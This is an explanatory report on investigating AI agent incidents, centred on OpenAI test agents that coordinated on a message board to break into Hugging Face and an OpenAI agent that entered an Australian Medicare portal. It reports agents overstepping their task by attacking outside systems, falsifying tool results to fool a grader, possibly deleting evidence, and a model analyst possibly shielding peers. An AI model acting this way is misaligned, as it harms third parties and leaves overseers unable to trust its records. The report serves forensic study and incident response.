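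Programs can also keep running after an agent stops. METR traced one message to a background program that sent it about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended, although the transcript may have been incomplete. A coordinated shutdown like the one Lu proposes would therefore have to cover shared servers as well as the agents' own tasks.

### Warning signs and shutdown

| Date in 2026 | Event |
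|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a message on the server asking others for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights on the server |
| June 27 | Staff trace a security alert to ExploitGym and the message board, but advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4 to 5 | The agents' traffic makes the server crash; staff find signs of the break-in and take it offline |
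| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its security tests with a rebuilt server |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | After another alert, OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| July 20 | The two companies connect their investigations |
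| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's clearest chance to prevent the attack came on June 27, two weeks before the break-in. By then, its staff had found both the message board and the test behind it. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 response, and who decided whether to restart the tests, did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

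OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced, in which AI models read other models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after the event, when it knew what to look for, and the June alert shows that staff may see a warning and still let a test continue.

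The response on July 19 was also slow compared with the speed at which agents work. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. An agent working at the invoice agent's pace of 20 calls a minute would make about 6,700 calls in that time. During those hours, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and took control of the machine that the package server ran on. At 17:11, somebody deleted programs and storage that the agents had created. The agents may have done this to remove evidence, but OpenAI's list of events does not identify who was responsible.

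OpenAI did not yet know that it was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

### What OpenAI kept, lost and rebuilt

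On July 5, OpenAI preserved the compromised server's storage before replacing the server. The new server started without the old messages, so the rebuild cleared the message board as a side effect. At least some of the earlier record survives, because OpenAI can still date and quote the May 12 message. METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, and no messages from the ten days before it.

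OpenAI saved more in its second response. On July 20 it copied the new message board, which had grown to about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these held messages or fragments of files that agents were sending each other. The agents had also stored files with an outside service, and OpenAI saved these before removing them from public view. These files contained the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two investigations. If responders had deleted everything the agents had put online, they might have taken longer to discover whom the agents had attacked.

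Meanwhile, responders terminated six groups of containers that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts, reinstalled the compromised machines and began rebuilding the whole cluster. OpenAI's report doesn't mention copying the machines' memory or disks first. If nobody did, there may be no record of programs that ran on those machines and weren't logged elsewhere.

The transcripts also had gaps. Sandboxes sometimes reset themselves, which erased the agent's recent activity from its transcript, and some transcripts stopped early. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the missing times from moments when an agent saw the time, for example by running a command that printed the date. When METR tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about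 nine hours, so the order of events across transcripts is usually but not always reliable.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks something external probably shut them down, but does not know what. Because they stopped, nobody knows how these agents would have used what they had taken from Hugging Face, or whether they would have submitted false evidence to the grader.

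### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They looked at which models took part, what instructions the models had, the order of events, how the agents reasoned and worked together, whether they concealed anything, and whether the test had encouraged them. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

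| Visit | Transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 to 31 | About 80, then about 280 | Not enough to draw confident conclusions |
| August 5 to 6 | About 285 | Investigators find that most of the relevant activity is missing |
| August 15 to 16 | About 1,300 | Investigators trace nearly all the messages and discover the false results |

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the second visit, it found that only about 30% of the messages about the attack came from agents in this set. For the third visit, it used a simpler rule and supplied ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the message board's location.

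METR then picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that sent them. It identified the probable sender of 99 and found the exact action that sent 93. METR concludes that its set includes the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is slightly too confident, because a sample of 100 with this result is also consistent with a true figure just under 95%, but the set was clearly much more complete than the earlier one. Checking a random sample this way is useful for any investigator who receives evidence selected by someone else.

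The fuller set showed that the agents had divided the work, so no single transcript would have been enough to explain the attack. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and later a way to read files on the company's servers, and another found a way to run commands there. Several more acted as coordinators and assigned tasks to the rest.

Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused. METR's search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a person, and none did.

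The agents also had trouble telling who had written what. They chose their own names on the board, and any agent could post under any name. On July 13, after one agent said it had accidentally posted as another, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages. METR could match the messages to transcripts, so it did not have to rely on the names.

### False results in the transcripts

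At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool results that an agent falsified. In some cases, the computer ran a different command from the one in the transcript. The agents shared their methods on the message board and improved them over several days. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, such as a harmless command followed by output it could not have produced.

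At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in changing their transcripts, or around half under a looser definition. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated grader, not people. Some also wanted to erase the record of when they first saw a flag they were not supposed to have. Agents edited or deleted log files inside their sandboxes, but OpenAI produced the real transcripts separately. METR found no case where an agent had changed an earlier entry in those transcripts, though it could not rule it out.

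The falsified transcripts still show what the model wrote and which commands it requested, including the steps it took to prepare the falsification, but they no longer reliably show what the computer did. An investigator who finds the point at which an agent took control of its tools can use the tool results from before that point as normal, but needs outside confirmation for later ones.

The message board could have been altered too. Agents tried to edit and delete messages, and METR did not see any attempt succeed. But OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained control of the system it ran on, and a hash computed that day could not reveal any earlier change. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them.

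Investigators therefore have to check any log that an agent can write to against something the agent could not change. If the invoice agent took control of the software that runs its tool calls, its transcript might show that it had saved a payment draft when it had actually uploaded 400 invoices. The company's network gateway would show the upload, and the accounting system would show no draft.

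Sending logs to another machine doesn't keep them independent if the agent can read that machine's password. At OpenAI, the secrets the agents read on July 19 included credentials for the monitoring tool. HANSARD's sealed recorders would help if they did not rely on the compromised computer to report what it had done.

### Where the accounts disagree

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model they used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model" and said they had been looking for test solutions. Later records corrected or added to several points in these first announcements.

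| Question | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| Which models attacked? | Hugging Face, July 16: unknown | METR: an internal prototype (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) |
| Was the main model due for release? | OpenAI, July 21: a "pre-release model" | OpenAI, July 28: a research prototype never meant for release |
| What did the agents want? | OpenAI, July 21: solutions to the test | METR: mainly information about the grader |
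| How many Hugging Face users' credentials did an agent find on July 10? | METR: two | OpenAI: 14 |
| Did the agents' tampering affect the logs? | OpenAI: not those its graders or monitors see | METR: yes, in about 7% of the transcripts it received |

METR's answer about motives is plausible but less certain than it looks. An AI analyst classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the grader, but 89 were also interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI is probably right about the number of credentials, since METR concentrated on the agents' behaviour and relied on the two companies for some technical details of the attack.

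The disagreement about the logs matters most. OpenAI's statement could be true if its graders and monitors use a separate record that the agents did not reach. But METR believes it had the real transcripts, the kind a grader would read. METR also gives a count and an example, which makes its account stronger. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing any separate record with METR's transcripts. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the inquiry's scope.

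Hugging Face's technical timeline, published on July 27, supports the general sequence. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the timeline's daily totals, which add up to about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677. METR found that messages between the agents peaked on the same day. This agreement is useful because the two counts come from different companies' records. However, the agents may also have had access to Hugging Face's records, since noze lists "cleanup" among the activities of the last day.

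The three accounts are not fully independent. OpenAI supplied METR's evidence and contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, and METR's work informed OpenAI's report. A detail that appears in all three may still come from a single source.

### Using a suspect to analyse the evidence

The 1,300 transcripts were too long for the investigators to read themselves. Many ran to several million tokens, and even at an average of one million, reading them all would take one person more than 30 working years. METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

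METR reports several mistakes. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed the falsified tool results entirely. A later search specifically for tampering found the 96 cases but missed some that the investigators knew about.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as harmless diagnostics. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the behaviour was less worrying because other agents had approved it. Anthropic's monitor had made a similar mistake with Mythos 5's reasoning.

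METR also warns that GPT-5.6 Sol may have misled it deliberately. The model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged it to protect them. METR did not catch the model lying, but is not confident that it would have. Ordinary error is the more likely explanation for the mistakes METR found. Still, either deliberate deception or ordinary error could make the agents look better than they were. METR's findings that the agents deceived people little or not at all are therefore weaker than its findings of misconduct, which a person can check by reading the relevant passage.

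Hugging Face used a model with no known part in the attack to analyze the logs. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. METR had trouble with the same kind of filter until OpenAI turned it off. Hugging Face says its analysis took hours instead of days, but gives no error rate.

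An investigator could reduce the risk by giving the same transcripts to models from two developers and having people read the passages on which the models disagree. Planting known falsifications among the transcripts and counting how many each model finds would also help. Random checks by people have the same weakness as small sets of replays. If people read 60 of 1,300 transcripts and found no serious deception, the full set could still contain about 60 cases.

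### Locking away the prototype

OpenAI kept the prototype but made it almost impossible to study. By July 23 it had locked down the weights of this family of models and reported shutting down all work that used the models, but on July 29 it found another copy still in use. It moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. OpenAI describes the prototype as deactivated, encrypted and restricted from research access. METR could not run it, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not either.

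The objection to this restriction is that it prevents replays of the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. For example, OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". The obvious explanation is that the message changed its mind, which investigators could test by replaying the prototype with and without the message. They could also rerun the agents that refused to take part, since a single refusal may be luck, as Anthropic found with its research model.

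GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but it is a limited substitute for the prototype because it had different training and played a much smaller part in the incident. OpenAI reports that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they ran with the software and instructions it uses for customers. It does not say whether those models included the prototype, so the result may not apply to the model that did most of the damage.

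The restriction is reasonable because the prototype had helped find unknown flaws in the system meant to contain it, and a careless replay would give it another chance to do so. Leaving copies in ordinary research storage would also make them easier to steal or to restart by mistake. Encrypting the weights, unlike deleting them, still allows a later investigation.

A reasonable compromise would be to let a few approved investigators run the prototype on machines with no outside connection, using simulated tools and a simulated message board. OpenAI's reports set conditions for bringing models back into use but do not offer outsiders this kind of access. The company would also need to preserve the harness and the serving software, because the weights alone may not reproduce the prototype's behavior in July.

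### How independent was the inquiry?

Outsiders were asking for more information well before August. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president had avoided journalists' questions while the company investigated. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue had asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study. The August reports answered many of the questions, but there are still reasons to doubt how independent the inquiry could be.

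Six days is very little time for such a large case. METR acknowledges that it left some analysis unread and could not recheck certain anecdotes after leaving OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned only two days, but it invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data and much faster access to its models, which METR says greatly improved the report. A report published after the second visit would have missed the false results, so a quick inquiry could have been misleading.

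The inquiry's narrow scope is a more serious problem. OpenAI chose the dates, and the period ended on July 13, before agents took over more of OpenAI's infrastructure and had their best opportunity to alter records. The inquiry also excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, so METR did not examine the June 27 decision to let the test continue. METR states these limits openly, but readers have only OpenAI's account of what happened after July 13.

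OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed only 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version had more than 100. METR says that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

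METR's openness makes the report more credible, but no one else can check the counts because the full transcripts stayed with OpenAI. OpenAI could deposit a sealed copy with a third party and let a second team examine it under the same confidentiality rules. That team could start with the days after July 13 and use a different model to read the transcripts.

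## The Australian Medicare breach: investigating an agent that someone else runs

Hugging Face detected its own break-in and shut OpenAI's agents out within days. Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, did not notice when an OpenAI agent got into one of its websites in June 2026, and only learned of it from an email in September. By then there was no intruder left to isolate, and OpenAI held the best evidence of why the agent had acted.

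### From the breach to the first question

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a website that lets anyone generate reports on Medicare spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare website. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds some later dates from the Guardian's reporting.

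| Date in 2026 (eastern Australia) | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, about 4 to 5 a.m. | 0 | The agent gets into the portal |
| August 12 | 54 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | 83 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | 84 | Services Australia finds the email in its daily check |
| September 15 | 88 | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and tells Australia's signals intelligence agency |
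| September 19 | 92 | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |
| September 22 | 95 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to June 18, which was the date in the United States, but it was already the next day in Australia. An investigator who searched the portal's logs for June 18, local time, would have searched the wrong day. AI Investigations tells responders to record all times in UTC, which avoids this mistake.

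OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. It found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had led it to search old training and evaluation runs. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated chips to search some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had informed over 100 organisations of incidents.

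### What each side could see

OpenAI had a record of the run and explained by email that the model had run commands on the server through the portal's public reporting page, without logging in. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. In its review, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in.

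Services Australia had the server, so its staff and security testers could examine the files and confirm the vulnerability, but they could not see the agent's instructions or reasoning. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the breach might not have been discovered without the email.

OpenAI's transcripts would show what the agent sent and what the server returned, but not anything else the server did. A finding of "no evidence" that personal information was accessed therefore covers only OpenAI's records. Serious harm is unlikely in any case, because the portal held what Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* describes as non-sensitive statistics. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) also reports Albanese saying that no personal information was believed to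 have been accessed "at this stage".

Outsiders had neither set of records, as neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs by September 25, according to *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026). Martin's news organisation instead examined old copies of the website in the Internet Archive. The portal's own code sent visitors who wanted statistics to a guest address that required no login, so the agent might only have followed the site's directions. The "internal file names" that Albanese mentioned might have come from a file the site published, and the files written to the server might have been chart images, which the portal created whenever someone requested one.

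This explains how the agent got in without a password, but not everything it did afterwards. A test file that an agent creates and reads back is not a chart image, and OpenAI's email describes the server carrying out the agent's instructions. Services Australia also confirmed a real vulnerability. However, the email is OpenAI's summary, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated". Albanese said that the agent had worked around repeated blocks on its requests. The blocked requests should appear both in OpenAI's transcript and in any surviving server logs, so comparing the two would be a good test of his account.

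Public records also helped outsiders link the breach to other activity. Martin reports that the research lab Transluce used entries on urlquery.net, a public website-scanning service, to show that agents had probed the Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites in May and June. The agents used real attack techniques, such as inserting database commands into web requests, while looking for ordinary data. OpenAI confirmed that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing.

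The government's inquiry looked mainly at how officials had responded. The government released only the recommendations on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), and has since published the findings. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but describes the company's later cooperation as constructive. It also finds that the government's cyber incident procedures were designed for malicious activity and did not suit a novel event like this one. Services Australia helped conduct the review, so the review is not an independent judgement of the agency's response.

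### What the delay cost

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and that it had since learned to inform people even with partial information. Waiting for a full account is reasonable if the aim is to avoid a false alarm, but a victim needs only a few facts to start saving evidence, such as the name of the affected system and the time of the breach. OpenAI must have had those by August 12.

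How much the wait harms the investigation depends on how long the victim keeps its logs. The next table shows how many days would have remained before a log entry from June 19 expired under four possible retention periods.

| Logs kept for | When OpenAI had documented the breach | When the email arrived | When the agency confirmed the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Already gone | Already gone | Already gone |
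| 60 days | 6 days left | Already gone | Already gone |
| 90 days | 36 days left | 7 days left | 2 days left |
| 180 days | 126 days left | 97 days left | 92 days left |

If the agency kept logs for 30 days, even an immediate warning in August would have come too late to save them. If it kept them for 60 days, an immediate warning would have come in time, but the logs would have been deleted during the four weeks OpenAI waited. If it kept them for 90 days, it would have had a week to save them when the email arrived, but only two days once it had confirmed the vulnerability. Anyone who receives such a notice should therefore copy the logs before checking the claim.

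Some evidence, such as a server's files and settings, is easier to lose than logs. Services Australia began "remediation and security hardening" while its staff were still investigating, and the site was offline by September 25. Unless someone had copied the server first, this work could have removed the agent's test file or changed the settings that had let it in. The agency also did not take up OpenAI's offer of "supporting evidence" for 12 days.

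### Full, partial and no access to the model

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that an investigation depends above all on what the investigator can reach, and distinguish three levels of access.

| Access | Typical investigator | What the investigator can preserve | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ("white-box") | The model's developer | Weights, training data and all the logs | A cause inside the model, with high confidence |
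| Partial ("grey-box") | A company that uses a rented model | Instructions, transcripts, document stores and settings | A partial account of how the input led to the action, with medium confidence |
| None ("black-box") | A regulator or outside response team | Inputs, outputs, times and the reported model version | A pattern of behaviour, with low confidence |

In an invented example, a financial firm's agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate, and those with less access reach narrower conclusions. The developer has full access and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The firm, with partial access, finds that a suspicious document in the agent's library does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that the checks on transactions ran as configured. The regulator builds an imitation of the model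 and shows that it behaves harmfully, but cannot tell whether the original cause was in the model or its input.

The invoice company has partial access, but Services Australia had less than the scheme's lowest level, black-box access, which normally lets an investigator at least send the model new questions. OpenAI's agent was internal, so Services Australia could not test it. But it had full access to its own server, and could potentially establish which files the agent had read with more certainty than OpenAI could. A victim may therefore be able to prove what happened to its systems but have almost no way to find out why. The scheme barely covers evidence from the victim's own systems.

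Dehghantanha and Homayoun also note that short-lived evidence may already be gone, while the most durable evidence, such as the weights and training data, usually stays with the developer. The party that first suffers the harm is therefore often the least able to explain it.

An investigator with full access can still reach the wrong conclusion. The researchers caution that methods such as tracing behaviour to training examples are approximate in large models and hard for others to repeat. Anthropic had full access to its own models and still had to withdraw its first explanation of their break-ins. The developer also has the most to lose if its model is found to be at fault, which is a good reason to give outsiders access on agreed terms, as OpenAI did with METR.

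### Proving which model acted

Someone investigating a rented model usually cannot keep it to re-examine years later, as they could a suspect's hard disk, and the provider may update or retire it in the meantime. In the invented example, the regulator has saved the transcripts and the reported version number, then learns that the firm's model has already changed, so any test it runs now would be on a different model.

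Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing tool "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model version, settings, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. They do not propose a mechanism, and the EU's AI Act does not define one.

One possible version would be a signed receipt for every answer. When the invoice agent's model returned an action, the provider would also send:

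- the time and the hashes of the request and the answer
- a hash identifying the model's weights
- the settings and the version of the serving software
- the provider's digital signature over all of these

The company would store the receipts on a machine the agent could not change, along with hashes of any documents the company's own harness had retrieved. Months later, the company could prove which model version the provider had named for the action that sent the invoices. Statistical tests can show that a model's answers have changed since then, but they cannot prove which version produced a particular answer.

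A signature proves only what the provider stated at the time. If a fault sent the request to the wrong server, as happened at Anthropic in August 2025, the provider might unknowingly sign a receipt listing the wrong configuration. A stronger system would have the hardware or an independent party confirm what ran. A receipt would identify a retired model but not preserve it, so the provider would also have to keep the weights and a working copy of the serving software.

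Such receipts would not have reached Services Australia, which received the agent's web requests but never dealt with the model. OpenAI would have had to find the receipts in its own records and hand them over. A signed identifier in agents' web requests could help victims more directly, because the operator could later match it to a run, although an agent trying to hide might remove it.

### What to isolate and what to request

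Victims and business customers can isolate what they own, but if a model belongs to someone else, they can only ask its owner to suspend it.

| | Victim, such as Services Australia | Business customer, such as the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | The affected server, open sessions, and any password or key the agent could have read | The agent's accounts, tokens and network connections |
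| Save | The server's disk and memory, web and firewall logs, and backups from before the breach | Transcripts, notes, settings, the harness version, and the logs of every connected service |
| Request | Exact times and network addresses, every request sent and reply received, a list of the data taken, the model's identity, and confirmation that the agent has stopped | Logs for the account and period, the exact model version, routing records, and warning before the model retires |

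Blocking an agent's network address may not keep it out, since the operator may run thousands of agents from many addresses. Closing the vulnerability is more reliable, once someone has copied the server.

A customer should send the provider a preservation request on the first day. AI Investigations recommends naming the account and the period, and asking the provider to keep the records past their normal deletion date. It also recommends saving the exact model name, version and endpoint immediately, because within weeks it may be impossible to find out what was running. It advises against asking the agent to explain itself early on, since a fluent but invented explanation could contaminate the record and influence what people remember. Staff should each write down what they remember before discussing it.

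The victim's request is harder to make because the victim may not know whose agent was responsible and has no contract with the operator. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that providers have no standard procedure for disclosing evidence, so outsiders often depend on voluntary cooperation. A customer can at least negotiate in advance for an incident notice deadline, the right to export logs, and longer retention on request.

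Victims will often want the operator to delete whatever the agent took, but deleting it could destroy the evidence of what was taken. Services Australia, for example, could ask OpenAI for a complete copy of the run and check the files in it against the server before agreeing to the deletion. Until then, OpenAI would have to keep the non-public files under restricted access.

Parnes complained in December 2026 that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells help with investigating attacks on cloud systems, and so has a commercial interest in persuading potential victims that they are unprepared. But the complaint is partly fair, because the October practices do not oblige a developer to warn anyone. In the Medicare case, the victim's chance of saving evidence depended almost entirely on how soon OpenAI emailed the victim and which address it used.

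### Duties to report and limits on keeping records

The EU's AI Act is more demanding. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems on the EU market to report serious incidents to the authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches EU laws protecting fundamental rights. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing, so the invoice agent would probably not be covered.

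In most cases, the provider must report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The deadline is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. If a company using the system discovers the incident, Article 26 requires the company to inform the provider and the authorities. If the company cannot reach the provider, it takes over the Article 73 duties.

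AI Investigations gives August 2, 2026 as Article 73's start date, which matches the Act's original timetable. But EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 can have little practical effect until the rules defining high-risk systems apply. A company should check which date covers its system before relying on these deadlines.

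Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. AI Investigations turns this into a general ban on patches, updates and tidying up settings, which is stricter than the law and could leave a dangerous system running. A provider can comply with the law and still act quickly by isolating the system, taking a snapshot, telling the authorities what it intends to change, and then making the repair.

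Article 12 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That would cover an 83-day delay like the one in Australia. But these duties are among the postponed rules, and they don't apply to an ordinary office agent or to an outside victim's web server.

Without such a duty, what survives depends on commercial retention periods. A preservation request cannot recover logs that the provider has already deleted, or prompts and answers that it never stored because of a zero-retention contract. The invoice company may have good reason to sign such a contract, since its prompts contain suppliers' bank details. If it signs one, it has to keep the full transcripts itself, because there is no second copy to check them against.

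Data protection law limits how long the company can keep transcripts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, although its right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims. This supports keeping the records of a specific incident, but not keeping every transcript for ever. A sensible policy would keep ordinary transcripts for a fixed period of several months, in case an incident is discovered late. After an incident, the company would copy the transcripts from the relevant period to restricted storage and set a date to review the copy. Sending that copy to a provider or investigator in another country can raise further legal questions.

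Australia has not yet settled its own rules. The recommendation that the government accepted is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, although *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the country will require AI companies to report hacks. *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that there is no new duty or start date yet, though the government is planning AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

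The details of such a law would determine how much it helped investigators. A 15-day deadline like the EU's, counted from August 12, would have required a report by August 27, two weeks before OpenAI's email. But the report would have gone to a regulator, and the portal's logs would already have been 69 days old. A duty to warn the victim immediately, and to keep the transcript and the model until the victim's investigators had finished with them, would have preserved more evidence.
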